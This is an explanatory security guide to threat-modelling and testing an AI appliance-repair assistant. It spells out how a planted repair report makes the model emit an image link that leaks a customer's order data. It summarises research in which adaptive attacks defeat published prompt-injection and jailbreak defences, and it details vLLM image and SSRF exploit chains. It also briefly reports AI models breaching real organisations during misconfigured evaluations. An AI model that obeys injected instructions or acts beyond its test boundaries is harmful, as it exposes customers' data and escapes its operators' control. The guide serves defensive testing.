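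A count of reported vulnerabilities can rise because there are more flaws, more people looking for them or more complete cataloguing. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (Jericho, 2015) responds to a news article that reported a three-year high in SQL injection vulnerabilities. The figures came from CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws that is not guaranteed to include every public disclosure.

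Incident counts also lack a denominator. Suppose attacks are reported on 30 of 1,000 recipe assistants and 10 of 50 repair assistants. Recipe assistants have three times as many reports, but their rate is 3%, compared with 20% for repair assistants. Without the number of applications in use, or better, the number of requests, nobody can turn OWASP's corpus into a probability for one company. The repair team can use the ranking to check for missing abuse cases, but it shouldn't copy the order into its own register.

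### The register for the repair assistant

The last column gives the lists most likely to lead a team to each case.

| No. | Abuse case | Attacker and entry point | Main harm | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A malformed image runs code | Anonymous customer; photo upload | Theft of credentials and customer data | STRIDE: elevation of privilege |
| A2 | An oversized image exhausts memory | Anonymous customer; photo upload | The service stops for everyone | STRIDE: denial of service; OWASP: unbounded consumption |
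| A3 | Hidden instructions in a photo trigger an order | Someone who controls what a customer photographs or uploads | The customer pays for an unwanted part | PHANTOM-B and OWASP: prompt injection; OWASP: excessive agency |
| A4 | A perturbed photo changes the diagnosis | Anonymous customer, or someone who gives a customer the picture | Dangerous advice | NIST: evasion |
| A5 | Text in a technician's report sends order data outside | Technician; repair report | A stranger obtains a customer's name, address and order | PHANTOM-B and OWASP: prompt injection; OWASP: improper output handling |
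| A6 | False advice ranks first | Technician; repair report | Injury, or purchase of the wrong part | OWASP: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses |
| A7 | A stored photo shows false evidence | Technician; photo in a report | Injury, or purchase of the wrong part | OWASP: data and model poisoning, vector and embedding weaknesses |
| A8 | A model file is replaced | Supplier, or someone using the supplier's account; model download | Altered answers for every customer | STRIDE: tampering; OWASP: supply chain |
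| A9 | Customer data is readable in traces | Insider with log access; monitoring service | Exposure of photos, addresses and prompts | LINDDUN: data disclosure; OWASP: sensitive information disclosure |
| A10 | One customer receives another's records | Another customer; cache, retrieval or order lookup | Exposure of photos and order histories | STRIDE: information disclosure; OWASP: sensitive information disclosure |

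A3 exposes a gap in the table of data flows. The table lists anyone who opens the page as able to write to the customer's photo. But a dishonest parts seller could do so without opening the page, by putting a printed label on a second-hand washing machine for the unsuspecting new owner to photograph. The team should add to the table anyone who controls what a customer photographs.

A10 may happen without an attacker. A customer could receive someone else's order through a caching error and report it the same day. The case still belongs in the register because a hostile customer who discovered the error could try to repeat it.

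The register leaves out ordinary wrong answers, such as an invented part number, because they don't involve anyone abusing the system. The team should list these errors separately and test for them. OWASP's incident record can't be used to work out how often they occur, but it suggests that practitioners underestimate them.

### A5 written out in full

A one-line entry is enough for a first meeting. Before testing a case, the team needs a fuller account.

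| Field | A5: text in a technician's report sends order data outside |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A technician with an account, or someone using a technician's password |
| Entry point | The text of a repair report |
| Preconditions | Retrieval selects the report. The customer's order details are in the same prompt. The model follows the hidden instruction. The web page loads images from outside addresses. |
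| Steps | 1. The technician writes a report that matches a common question and hides an instruction in it. 2. The application stores the report. 3. A logged-in customer asks the question and mentions an order. 4. The application puts the report and the order details into the model's input. 5. The model writes an image link that contains the order details. 6. The customer's browser requests the image and so delivers the details to the technician's server. |
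| Harm | The technician obtains the customer's name, address and purchases, and can repeat this with every customer who asks a similar question |
| Existing control | Order lookup relies on the login session, so each attack exposes only that customer's orders. The system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in reports, which may lower the success rate. |
| Test | In a copy of the system, plant a harmless version of the report and create an invented order with a unique code in it. Count the runs in which the code reaches a server that the team controls. |
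| Owner | The developer responsible for the page that displays answers |

The customer doesn't have to click anything, because browsers fetch images automatically. OWASP's new list includes this kind of automatic fetching under improper output handling, according to an August 2026 summary by the security company Invicti. The order confirmation page doesn't stop this attack, because the attack doesn't place an order.

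Each precondition suggests a place to stop the attack. The model's compliance is the hardest precondition to rule out, but the developer of the web page can block images from outside addresses with ordinary code. The developer therefore owns A5, although many companies would assign it to whoever looks after the model. The owner should be a named person, because a case assigned to "the AI team" can go unaddressed for a long time.

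The test counts what reaches the server rather than links in the answer, because a link may be broken or the page may refuse to load it. The team should also record runs where a link appears but nothing reaches the server, since they show that the model followed the instruction and something else prevented the harm.

### Ranking the cases before any tests

For systems used on a massive scale, Microsoft recommends ranking risks by impact and using likelihood to choose the response. A rare but severe failure may go to human reviewers, while a frequent one needs automatic controls. Microsoft argues that the common method of scoring impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores doesn't work at this scale, because a low likelihood can make a severe risk look unimportant.

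Suppose a failure occurs once in a million requests and the service handles five million requests a day:

5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5 failures a day

That comes to 1,825 failures a year. The company can probably tolerate that many mildly confusing answers, but it can't tolerate that many answers telling customers to work on a live circuit. In Microsoft's example, a one-in-a-million behaviour occurs thousands of times a day, which would take billions of daily interactions. At the same rate, a repair assistant with 10,000 requests a day would average one such failure every 100 days.

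Multiplying likelihood by impact is sound if the team uses real quantities, because failures per year times harm per failure gives expected harm per year. At five million requests a day, a failure that affects one in a million requests happens about five times a day. A team that gives it a likelihood score of 1 without considering the number of requests will miss this. The 1-to-5 scores are also only ranks, so an impact of 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as an impact of 2.

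The likelihood figure is even less reliable for deliberate attacks. A rate per request suits accidents, which occur more or less at random. But an attacker who finds a photo that works can upload it a thousand times or share it with others, so past rates don't predict future ones well.

Human review of rare failures is also difficult in practice. One employee could easily read five bad answers a day, but would first have to find them among five million. An automatic filter that caught all five but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the rest would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day. Microsoft's recommendation therefore depends on how well the company can detect the failure.

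The next table applies both methods to the register. The scores are illustrative guesses for the repair company, made before testing and without credit for untested controls. The last column uses likelihood only to break ties.

| Case | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Rank by product | Rank by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A6 False advice | 5 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| A1 Malformed image | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4= | 2= |
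| A7 False photo evidence | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4= | 2= |
| A4 Perturbed photo | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9= | 4= |
| A8 Replaced model file | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9= | 4= |
| A9 Readable traces | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| A5 Order data sent outside | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| A10 Another customer's records | 4 | 2 | 8 | 7= | 8 |
| A3 Order triggered by photo | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| A2 Oversized image | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7= | 10 |

The replaced model file is joint last by product and joint fourth by impact. Its product is low only because the team guessed a likelihood of 1. Raising that to 2 would double the product to 10, tying with the malformed image. The impact score is easier to defend because the team knows that every answer passes through the model files.

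But a strict ranking by impact would put the readable traces sixth, behind the perturbed photo. The team should deal with the traces in the first week, because they already expose customers' data to staff and the monitoring service, and the company could stop sending full photos fairly quickly. Microsoft's method allows for this if "priority" means how much attention a risk deserves rather than its place in a queue. The team should use impact to decide which cases it must test before release, and fix any constant problem straight away if it is easy to fix. It should also write a reason beside each likelihood score, so that the testers know which guess to replace.

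## Designing tests whose results can be trusted

The likelihood scores in the register are guesses, and tests can replace them with measured rates. But a test can easily give a reassuring result for the wrong reason. For example, if retrieval never selects the hostile report, the model cannot follow its instructions, and the team may credit a defence that did nothing.

### Turning an abuse case into a test

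To test A5, in which a technician's report leaks order details through an image link, the team plants a long random string, which security testers call a canary, in an invented order. An ordinary script then searches the log of the team's own server for the string. The string has no other reason to be there, so a match is close to proof of a leak. The script should also search for simple disguises, such as the string reversed or encoded in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as letters and digits.

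*AgentSecBench* (2026) plants one marker and changes one input in each hostile task, so testers can trace a leak to the input that caused it. It pairs each hostile task with a clean one that keeps the instructions and permitted content but omits the unauthorised part. For A5, the clean control is the same question and report without the hidden instruction. If the canary leaks in the clean run too, something other than the injection is causing the leak.

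The team also needs to know that the attack could have worked. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, checks this by giving the attacker's task to the model as an ordinary request. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found the small model Gemma3-4B harder to attack than Qwen3-4B but also worse at its normal work. They suspect that some of its resistance came from an inability to follow complicated instructions, including the attacker's. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), one detector wrongly flagged the secrets the attacker was supposed to steal as attacks and removed them, so the theft was impossible whatever the model did. The paper excludes those tasks from its results.

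Every run in a series should use the same version of the system. The team should record:

- hashes of the model files, including the chat template and image settings;
- the system prompt and a snapshot of the knowledge base;
- the embedding model and the number of passages retrieved;
- the randomness setting, output limit and random seed;
- the resized photo, the assembled prompt, the full output and any tool calls.

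Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often can't correct a flawed success rate afterwards unless they logged their experiments in great detail. A team using a provider's model can't freeze it, so with each test run it should record the version and date and repeat a few control cases.

### Four outcomes in each run

A single "pass" or "fail" does not show where an attack stopped. The team should record four outcomes separately, as in this invented example of 200 runs of A5.

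| Outcome | Evidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The payload reached the model | The hidden instruction is in the assembled prompt | 140 |
| The model followed it | The answer contains an image link with the canary | 21 |
| The application acted | The web page tried to load the link | 6 |
| Harm occurred | The canary reached the test server | 4 |

The harm rate is 4 in 200 runs, or 2%. But the model received the instruction in 140 runs and followed it in 21 of them, or 15%. Most of the harmless runs were harmless because the model did not follow the instruction (119 runs) or because retrieval chose other passages (60 runs). A technician could weaken both protections with a better-worded report. For an attack through a photo, the tester has to look at the resized picture to decide whether the payload reached the model, because resizing may have made the writing illegible.

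Published attack success rates often measure an outcome that comes before harm. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as successful when the model requested the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the right details. Code scored the attacks consistently, but an attack would count as a success even if the application then rejected the request and no harm followed.

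### Three rates, and graders that get them wrong

The team needs three figures for each defence:

- The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the harm defined beforehand occurred.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the defence blocks.
- The loss of normal usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks the application completes without the defence, minus the share it completes with it.

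The loss of usefulness can be large. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with a detector from Protect AI. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also measures usefulness during an attack. By that measure, a defence fails if it spots the hostile report but leaves the customer without an answer.

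Code can search for a canary, but it can't easily judge whether repair advice is dangerous, so teams often give that job to a language model, called an automated grader. Hofer and colleagues compared one with AgentDojo's coded checks. The grader caught every real success, but when the target was OpenAI's GPT-5, only 29.4% of the attacks it marked as successful had succeeded. Its overall accuracy was still 85.9%, because most attacks failed and it usually recognised the failures. Many of the errors probably arose because the grader scored the model's apparent intention in its first response, while the code checked what had changed in the simulated environment.

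Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect on the attack success rate. Let a be the true rate, t the share of real successes that the grader catches and f the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

In their example, attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but it reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other. On the first system, it catches 90% of successes and misreads 30% of failures as successes. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%. The relative error is larger when successes are rare. With a true rate of 1%, a grader that catches 90% of successes and misreads 5% of failures reports 5.9%.

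A grader can also distort the other two rates. It may count a sensible request for a clearer photo as a block, which raises the false-positive rate, or miss a block that the application phrased as polite general advice. When grading usefulness, it may score a long, confident answer higher even if the part number is wrong, so code should check part numbers against the catalogue.

To check the grader, people who know appliances should label a sample of answers without seeing its verdicts. The sample should include answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged, or the team won't find the successful attacks it missed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each system and attack method. An attacking program can also learn to exploit the score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the program learned to score well just by repeating the target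 phrase many times. They checked all their attacks by hand for this kind of exploit.

### What a clean result allows

Suppose the team runs A5 100 times and the canary never arrives. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the team sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

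One hundred trials without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper limit when no attack succeeds. At a 3% rate, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
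| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even 0.1% may be too high, since an accidental fault at that rate would cause ten failures in 10,000 requests.

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that no result affects another. Repeating one report 100 times with the model's randomness turned off breaks this assumption, because the repeats amount to roughly one trial. Ten reports repeated ten times each count as between 10 and 100 trials. The team should vary the report, the question and the photo, and state both the number of runs and the number of distinct versions.

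Two kinds of attack can have similar average success rates but break very different shares of the test cases. Hofer and colleagues tried two kinds on GPT-5, one tailored to each task and one written to work across many tasks. Their average success rates were 4.5% and 4.7%, but the tailored attacks broke about 14% of the test cases at least once, while the general ones broke 30%.

Attacks are also not independent when each builds on the last. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups that protected planted secrets. Only one set-up never leaked, in 15,000 attacks. It used application code to check each answer before the user received it. If those attacks had been independent, dividing 3 by 15,000 would give an upper limit of 0.02% on the leak rate, but the attacking program based new attacks on earlier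 ones.

A success rate also needs to be reported with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one method for getting past a model's safety training had scored 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 responses per request, any of which could count as a success, while the second had only one. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. *Fair ASR* (2026) plots the success rate against the number of calls to the model, so that readers can compare methods at the same number of calls.

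### Why fixed attack lists overstate safety

The attacks on a fixed list were written before the test, often for older models. Developers can train a model or filter on these attacks, and it may still fail when one is reworded. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes this from refining an attack query by query using the system's responses. A serious test should include both kinds of attack.

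Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection. Others protect against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get past the model's safety training. They fall into four groups:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
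- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose replacement words. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that come closer to success. In the search method, a language model uses feedback to rewrite promising attempts. The fourth kind was human attacks, gathered through a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

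The table gives their results on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack was a standard template from the benchmark, and the search attack could query the system up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
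| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Search attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, although its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time, and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers redirected the model to their own task with over 80% accuracy, about what they would expect with no defence.

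The results for GPT-5 Mini with no added defence may be the most useful warning for a small team. The fixed template attack never worked, but the search attack worked 75% of the time. A team that tested only the template attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

The human participants did better still. In the 29 scenarios that both they and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since it pools many people's attempts against a single run of the search. The study left out designs in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack couldn't succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The results therefore don't show that every defence fails.

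### How large a budget the attacker should have

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They want to know whether a defence works, and they leave it to others to measure how much computation is needed to break it. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day doesn't offer real computational security.

The cost of an attack still matters to a company deciding what to deploy. *SecPO* (2026) presents a training method that raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90, and the average number of queries from 109 to 227. This could discourage someone who wants a free pump, but probably not a technician who could use one report to collect addresses from hundreds of customers, since that technician pays the $35 only once. Nasr and colleagues' attacks didn't need huge budgets either. Successful searches took a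 median of between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, show how much the result depends on the attacker. They had 16 AI agents share notes while attacking a model, with at most 320 queries per scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and 66% after the full budget. Against a weaker attacking model, it resisted in every scenario for the first 150 queries. Three recent open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios at the full budget. The tests were harsh because the attacker's goals were harmless tool calls, which a model has less reason to refuse, and because the Gemini models ran without their external protections.

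A limit on queries does less to constrain attacks on the repair assistant, because an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy of its open-weight model. Practising on a different model is less useful. Hofer and colleagues found that strings of odd-looking text that had worked on Qwen3-4B worked 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team should therefore test with unlimited practice on its own model and a realistic limit on reports submitted to the live service. It should publish both allowances and the name of the attacking model with the result.

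A small company may not have an attack specialist. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes using coding assistants such as Claude Code to read a defence's code and write attacks against it. This raised attack success rates against three defences by up to 50–60%. The team could do the same with its own prompt-assembly code, then ask someone who didn't build the defence to spend a day trying to break it.

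### Tools for running the tests

Four open-source tools cover much of the routine work. NVIDIA's garak scans models with ready-made attacks. Microsoft's PyRIT supplies components for building attacks, including multi-turn attacks. Promptfoo generates and runs tests from a configuration file. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute, is a general evaluation framework.

| Tool | Images | Retrieval | What the team must add |
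|---|---|---|---|
| garak | A small set of attacks on image-and-text models | Instructions hidden in sample documents | A connection to the whole application, and checks for its own harms |
| PyRIT | Can write attack text onto a picture | Can plant text in a document that the application later reads | The scenario and the check for harm |
| promptfoo | Can turn attack text into a picture | Tests for indirect injection and poisoned documents | Realistic reports and canaries |
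| Inspect | Accepts pictures as test inputs | The tester builds the retrieval step | The attacks themselves |

Inspect or PyRIT is probably the better base for testing A5, because the test has to follow a report from the knowledge base to the browser. Garak and promptfoo are quicker for a first scan. More specialised tools include Anamorpher, for text that appears only when software shrinks a photo, and file scanners, for model packages. All these tools change often, so the team should record which release it used.

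Withstanding an open-source attack tool is weak evidence that an application would withstand a determined attacker. Kurakin and colleagues describe Prompt Siren, built by Meta's researchers, as the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker. It succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's protections switched on, while Kurakin and colleagues' own attacker succeeded in 6 within 25 queries.

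OWASP's AI Testing Guide helps the team decide what to test. It groups its tests into application, model, infrastructure and data, and includes a separate test for indirect prompt injection. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, so the team should treat it as a checklist under development rather than a standard to certify against.

### Keeping the tests away from real systems

The test copy of the repair assistant needs its own knowledge base, order system, monitoring account and passwords, and all its customer data should be invented. The fake order system should record requests without buying anything. The test machine should hold no real credentials, because a malformed image that runs code could read them. The team should run tests with malformed images in a virtual machine and delete it afterwards.

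Network rules should block every outside address by default, and the canary server should be inside the closed network. If a provider runs the model, the team can open a single route to that provider. Telling the model to stay inside the test environment doesn't isolate it. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations.

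Before each series, the team should try to reach an ordinary outside website from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. The team should also send the canary to the test server by hand and confirm that it arrives, because every attack will appear to fail if that connection is broken.

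## Testing uploaded images as files

Two cases in the register, the malformed image that runs code (A1) and the oversized image that exhausts memory (A2), do their harm before the model processes anything. Only ordinary code handles the image at that stage, and a file that crashes a decoder once will usually crash it again, so these tests need fewer repeats than tests of prompt injection.

### From upload to cache

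The customer's browser sends the photo with a filename and a declared type, and the sender can forge both. A very large file can fill the disk. If the application doesn't check the filename, a name that contains folder names can make it save the file in the wrong place.

A type check that reads only a file's name and declared type gives little protection. Pillow, a widely used Python imaging library, chooses a decoder from the file's contents. A file named "washer.jpg" can therefore pass the check and still reach Pillow's decoder for JPEG 2000, a rarer format that the team never meant to accept.

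Decoding carries the most risk. Most image decoders are written in C, which doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it has set aside. If a decoder relies on a wrong number in the file, it can overwrite neighbouring data.

Photos also carry metadata, such as the camera's orientation and sometimes the location, which matters again once the application stores traces. *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026), in GitLab's database of security advisories, describes how vLLM ignored the orientation, so the model could receive a photo upside down while people saw it upright. In some transparent PNG files, faint elements became solid for the model. According to Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the full advisory, Pillow also loaded only the first frame of an animated file. In all these cases, an employee who checked the upload could approve a different picture from the one the model received.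 The vLLM project has since merged a fix.

Resizing code can fail on images with unusual shapes, and resizing can also change which text the model can read. *PYSEC-2026-143* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source flaws, records that a crafted one-pixel image shut down vLLM servers running Idefics3 models. The flaw affected versions from 0.6.4 until the fix in 0.12.0. After resizing, the server may cache the processed image under a key, which must be different for every image.

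### How an error message exposed vLLM servers

CVE-2026-22778, published on 2 February 2026, is a chain of two flaws in vLLM and the libraries it used. When someone sent an invalid image, Pillow produced an error message containing a server memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8.

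The attacker has to guess because address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory. Even an attacker who can overwrite memory must know where useful code is to redirect the program to it, and a wrong guess will often crash the program. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that the leaked address, on the heap (the memory a program requests as it runs), lay before the standard C library. The address therefore narrowed the search for that library's functions, one of which runs operating-system commands.

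The other flaw was in the JPEG 2000 decoder of FFmpeg, a set of video tools. OpenCV, the library vLLM used to decode video, included its own copy of FFmpeg. The decoder kept brightness data in a large block of memory and colour data in two smaller ones. A field in the file assigned data to the blocks, and the decoder followed it without checking their sizes. For example, if the field assigns 1,000,000 bytes of brightness data to a colour block with room for 250,000, the decoder writes 750,000 bytes past the end of the block. An attacker can control how much memory is overwritten by choosing the picture's dimensions. The overwritten memory can include an address that the program later uses to find its next instruction.

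To combine the flaws, an attacker would send an invalid image, read the address in the reply and then send a link to a video made of JPEG 2000 frames. vLLM would download and decode the video, and the attacker could run commands on the server.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) lists versions from 0.8.3 up to but not including 0.14.1 as affected, and rates the severity at 9.8 out of 10. A default installation required no login, and an API key did not prevent the attack because the `/invocations` route accepted requests without one. vLLM's documentation, *Security*, still lists that route as unprotected and advises operators to put the server behind a reverse proxy that forwards only approved kinds of request. Version 0.14.1 removed the addresses from error messages and updated OpenCV.

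Only deployments that served a video model were exposed to the full attack, so the "millions" in OX Security's title may be too high. The article cites more than three million downloads a month, but one company can download a package many times, and the count includes downloads for servers with no video model. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) listed no known exploitation on 3 February, but that was only a day after publication, too early to be reassuring.

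The repair company could easily misjudge its exposure. Its web page accepts only photos, but Qwen3-VL and many similar models also accept video. Anyone who could reach the model server directly could have sent it a video link. Updating the operating system's copy of FFmpeg would not have helped, because OpenCV used its own copy. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* traces the overflow to a flaw with a separate identifier, CVE-2025-9951, so a team that searched only for vLLM advisories could have missed the decoder problem.

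### A small file that fills the memory

An image's compressed size is a poor guide to the memory it needs. An RGB image normally uses three bytes per pixel, one for each colour:

30,000 × 30,000 × 3 = 2,700,000,000 bytes, or 2.7 GB

PNG compression can shrink uniform data about a thousandfold, so a single-colour picture of this size can fit in a file of under 3 MB, which is smaller than many phone photos.

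The real memory use may be higher. vLLM's default limit is 178,956,970 pixels, which its documentation equates to about 680 MB for an RGB image. That is four bytes per pixel, so the example would need 3.6 GB. Resizing may also require a second copy of the image in memory.

vLLM would reject the example because it has about five times the permitted number of pixels. But ten simultaneous uploads just under the limit would need about 6.8 GB. The repair company can choose a much lower limit, since a photo of 3,072 by 2,304 pixels has only about 7 million. A limit of 50 million would accept most phone photos and keep each one to about 200 MB.

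A limit on upload size alone is not enough, because a file can become much larger when decoded. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026), a 25 MB audio file expanded to about 14.9 GB when vLLM decoded it. Limits also fail if one route skips them. By default, vLLM took at most 32 frames from a video, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) describes a way to avoid that limit by submitting the video as a list of JPEG frames. One request with thousands of frames could crash the server in versions from 0.7.0 until the fix in 0.19.0.

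### When the server fetches the picture

Many model servers accept a link to an image and download it, which lets whoever sends the link choose where the server connects. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker uses this to make the server send a request they could not send directly, for example to a database inside the company's network. A common target is the cloud metadata service, which a rented server can reach at an internal address and often use to obtain temporary credentials.

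vLLM has had to fix this problem three times. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) covers versions from 0.5.0 until 0.11.0, which placed too few restrictions on where the server could connect. An attacker could use the server to scan the internal network or send false measurements to a management system. Later versions could restrict the host, but NVD reports that the code used two Python libraries to read the link, and they interpreted backslashes differently. The check could find a permitted host in a link that led the server somewhere else. OSV's *vLLM has SSRF Protection Bypass* describes the same weakness in the repaired version, where the check and the download still used different libraries. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* gives 0.17.0 as the version that fixed it. Averlon and NVD disagree about whether the previous repair arrived in 0.15.1 or 0.14.1, but a team running 0.17.0 or later should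 have both.

Attackers have used this kind of flaw quickly. In April 2026, Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reported attacks on LMDeploy, another toolkit for serving vision-language models. OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) says that versions before 0.12.3 fetched any link they received. Sysdig recorded the attack on a honeypot, a decoy server set up to observe intruders. Chizhik's *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626* (2026) says that the first attempt came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared, and that the attacker tried the cloud metadata service and two databases in under eight minutes. The honeypot shows that someone was looking for real servers, but not how many of them lost data. Chizhik asks why companies put model servers in the same part of the network as their databases.

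Customers upload files, so the repair assistant doesn't need image links. Its code should send the image data to the model server and reject any request that contains a link. If the team later wants to load photos from its own storage by link, it can restrict vLLM to the storage domain and turn off redirects, which could otherwise send the server to a different host. A firewall rule that blocks the server's other outgoing connections would still work if the link check failed.

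### Two pictures with one cache key

In the vLLM cache flaw described earlier, CVE-2025-46722, the image hash omitted the dimensions. Debian notes that it also omitted the mode, which records how the bytes represent colour. An RGB image of 30 by 100 pixels and a greyscale image of 90 by 100 each contain 9,000 bytes, and if those bytes are identical, the two images have the same hash.

OSV's *vLLM has a Weakness in MultiModalHasher Image Hashing Implementation* rates the flaw at only 4.2 out of 10. This seems fair, because an attacker needs the other picture's exact pixels and can hardly guess them for a stranger's photo. A diagram from a public manual is an easier target. The attacker could first upload the same pixels with different dimensions, and customers who later sent the original might get answers based on a scrambled picture.

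A careless choice of identifier is probably a bigger danger for the repair company. vLLM lets an application supply an identifier for each image, which the server uses instead of a hash. If the developers used filenames, two customers who uploaded "IMG_0001.jpg" would share a cache entry, and the second customer would get an answer about the first customer's kitchen. The application should use long random identifiers or leave the field empty so that vLLM hashes the image. vLLM also accepts a secret "cache salt" for each customer, but the salt separates only one of the three caches involved, so repeated identifiers would still be unsafe.

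### The test set

In the isolated test copy, the team should submit each file through the web page and then send it directly to the model server. Sending it directly shows whether the server has any protection of its own.

| Test | What to submit | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed headers | A truncated JPEG; a PNG with a false length field; random bytes named as a photo | The application rejects the file within the time limit and returns a fixed message with no memory address, file path or library name. The next valid photo works. |
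| Extreme dimensions | A single-colour PNG of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels; a one-pixel image; a strip one pixel high | The application rejects the file before decoding it, and memory use barely changes. Another customer's request succeeds at the same time. |
| Mismatched types | A GIF and a JPEG 2000 file, both renamed as JPEGs | The application rejects both from their contents. No decoder for an unapproved format runs. |
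| Animated files | A GIF and a PNG whose second frame differs from the first; a file with thousands of frames | The application rejects the file. If the team decides to accept animations, staff and the model receive the same single frame. |
| Rotation and transparency | A photo with an orientation tag; a PNG with transparent areas | The picture that reaches the model matches the one in the browser. |
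| Internal URLs | A link to the team's test server; a link to a permitted site that redirects there; a link that two libraries read differently | The test server's log shows no connection. |
| Cache collisions | Two images with the same pixel bytes but different dimensions or modes | The cache holds two entries, and each answer describes the right picture. |

To confirm that the internal-URL test can detect a failure, the team should first turn off the link check and firewall rule in the test copy and make sure a connection appears in the log.

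These files test for known kinds of failure and are unlikely to reveal a new decoder flaw. A fuzzer, a program that makes thousands of small changes to valid files and watches for crashes, is more likely to find one. For a small company, listing every decoder on its servers, including copies bundled inside other packages, is probably a better use of a day.

### Standard controls and their limits

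The first control is to accept only a few formats and to identify each file's format from its contents. JPEG and PNG are enough for the repair assistant, although the page may have to convert iPhone photos, which often use another format. This control keeps files away from rarely used decoders but does not protect against flaws in the JPEG and PNG decoders.

The application should enforce minimum and maximum pixel limits before decoding an image. This check relies on the dimensions stated in the file, which may be false. vLLM's documentation describes a similar problem with audio, where a forged header can get past the duration limit, so vLLM also limits the memory that decoding may use. The team should set a memory limit for decoding images too, stop any decoding that takes more than a few seconds, and cap simultaneous uploads.

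The application should decode images in a separate process or container with no network access or credentials. An attacker who takes control of the decoder then can't reach the order system or send photos out. But the attacker could still alter the decoded picture, or read other customers' photos if the same process handles them. Using a new process for each upload reduces the risk to other customers' photos but is slower.

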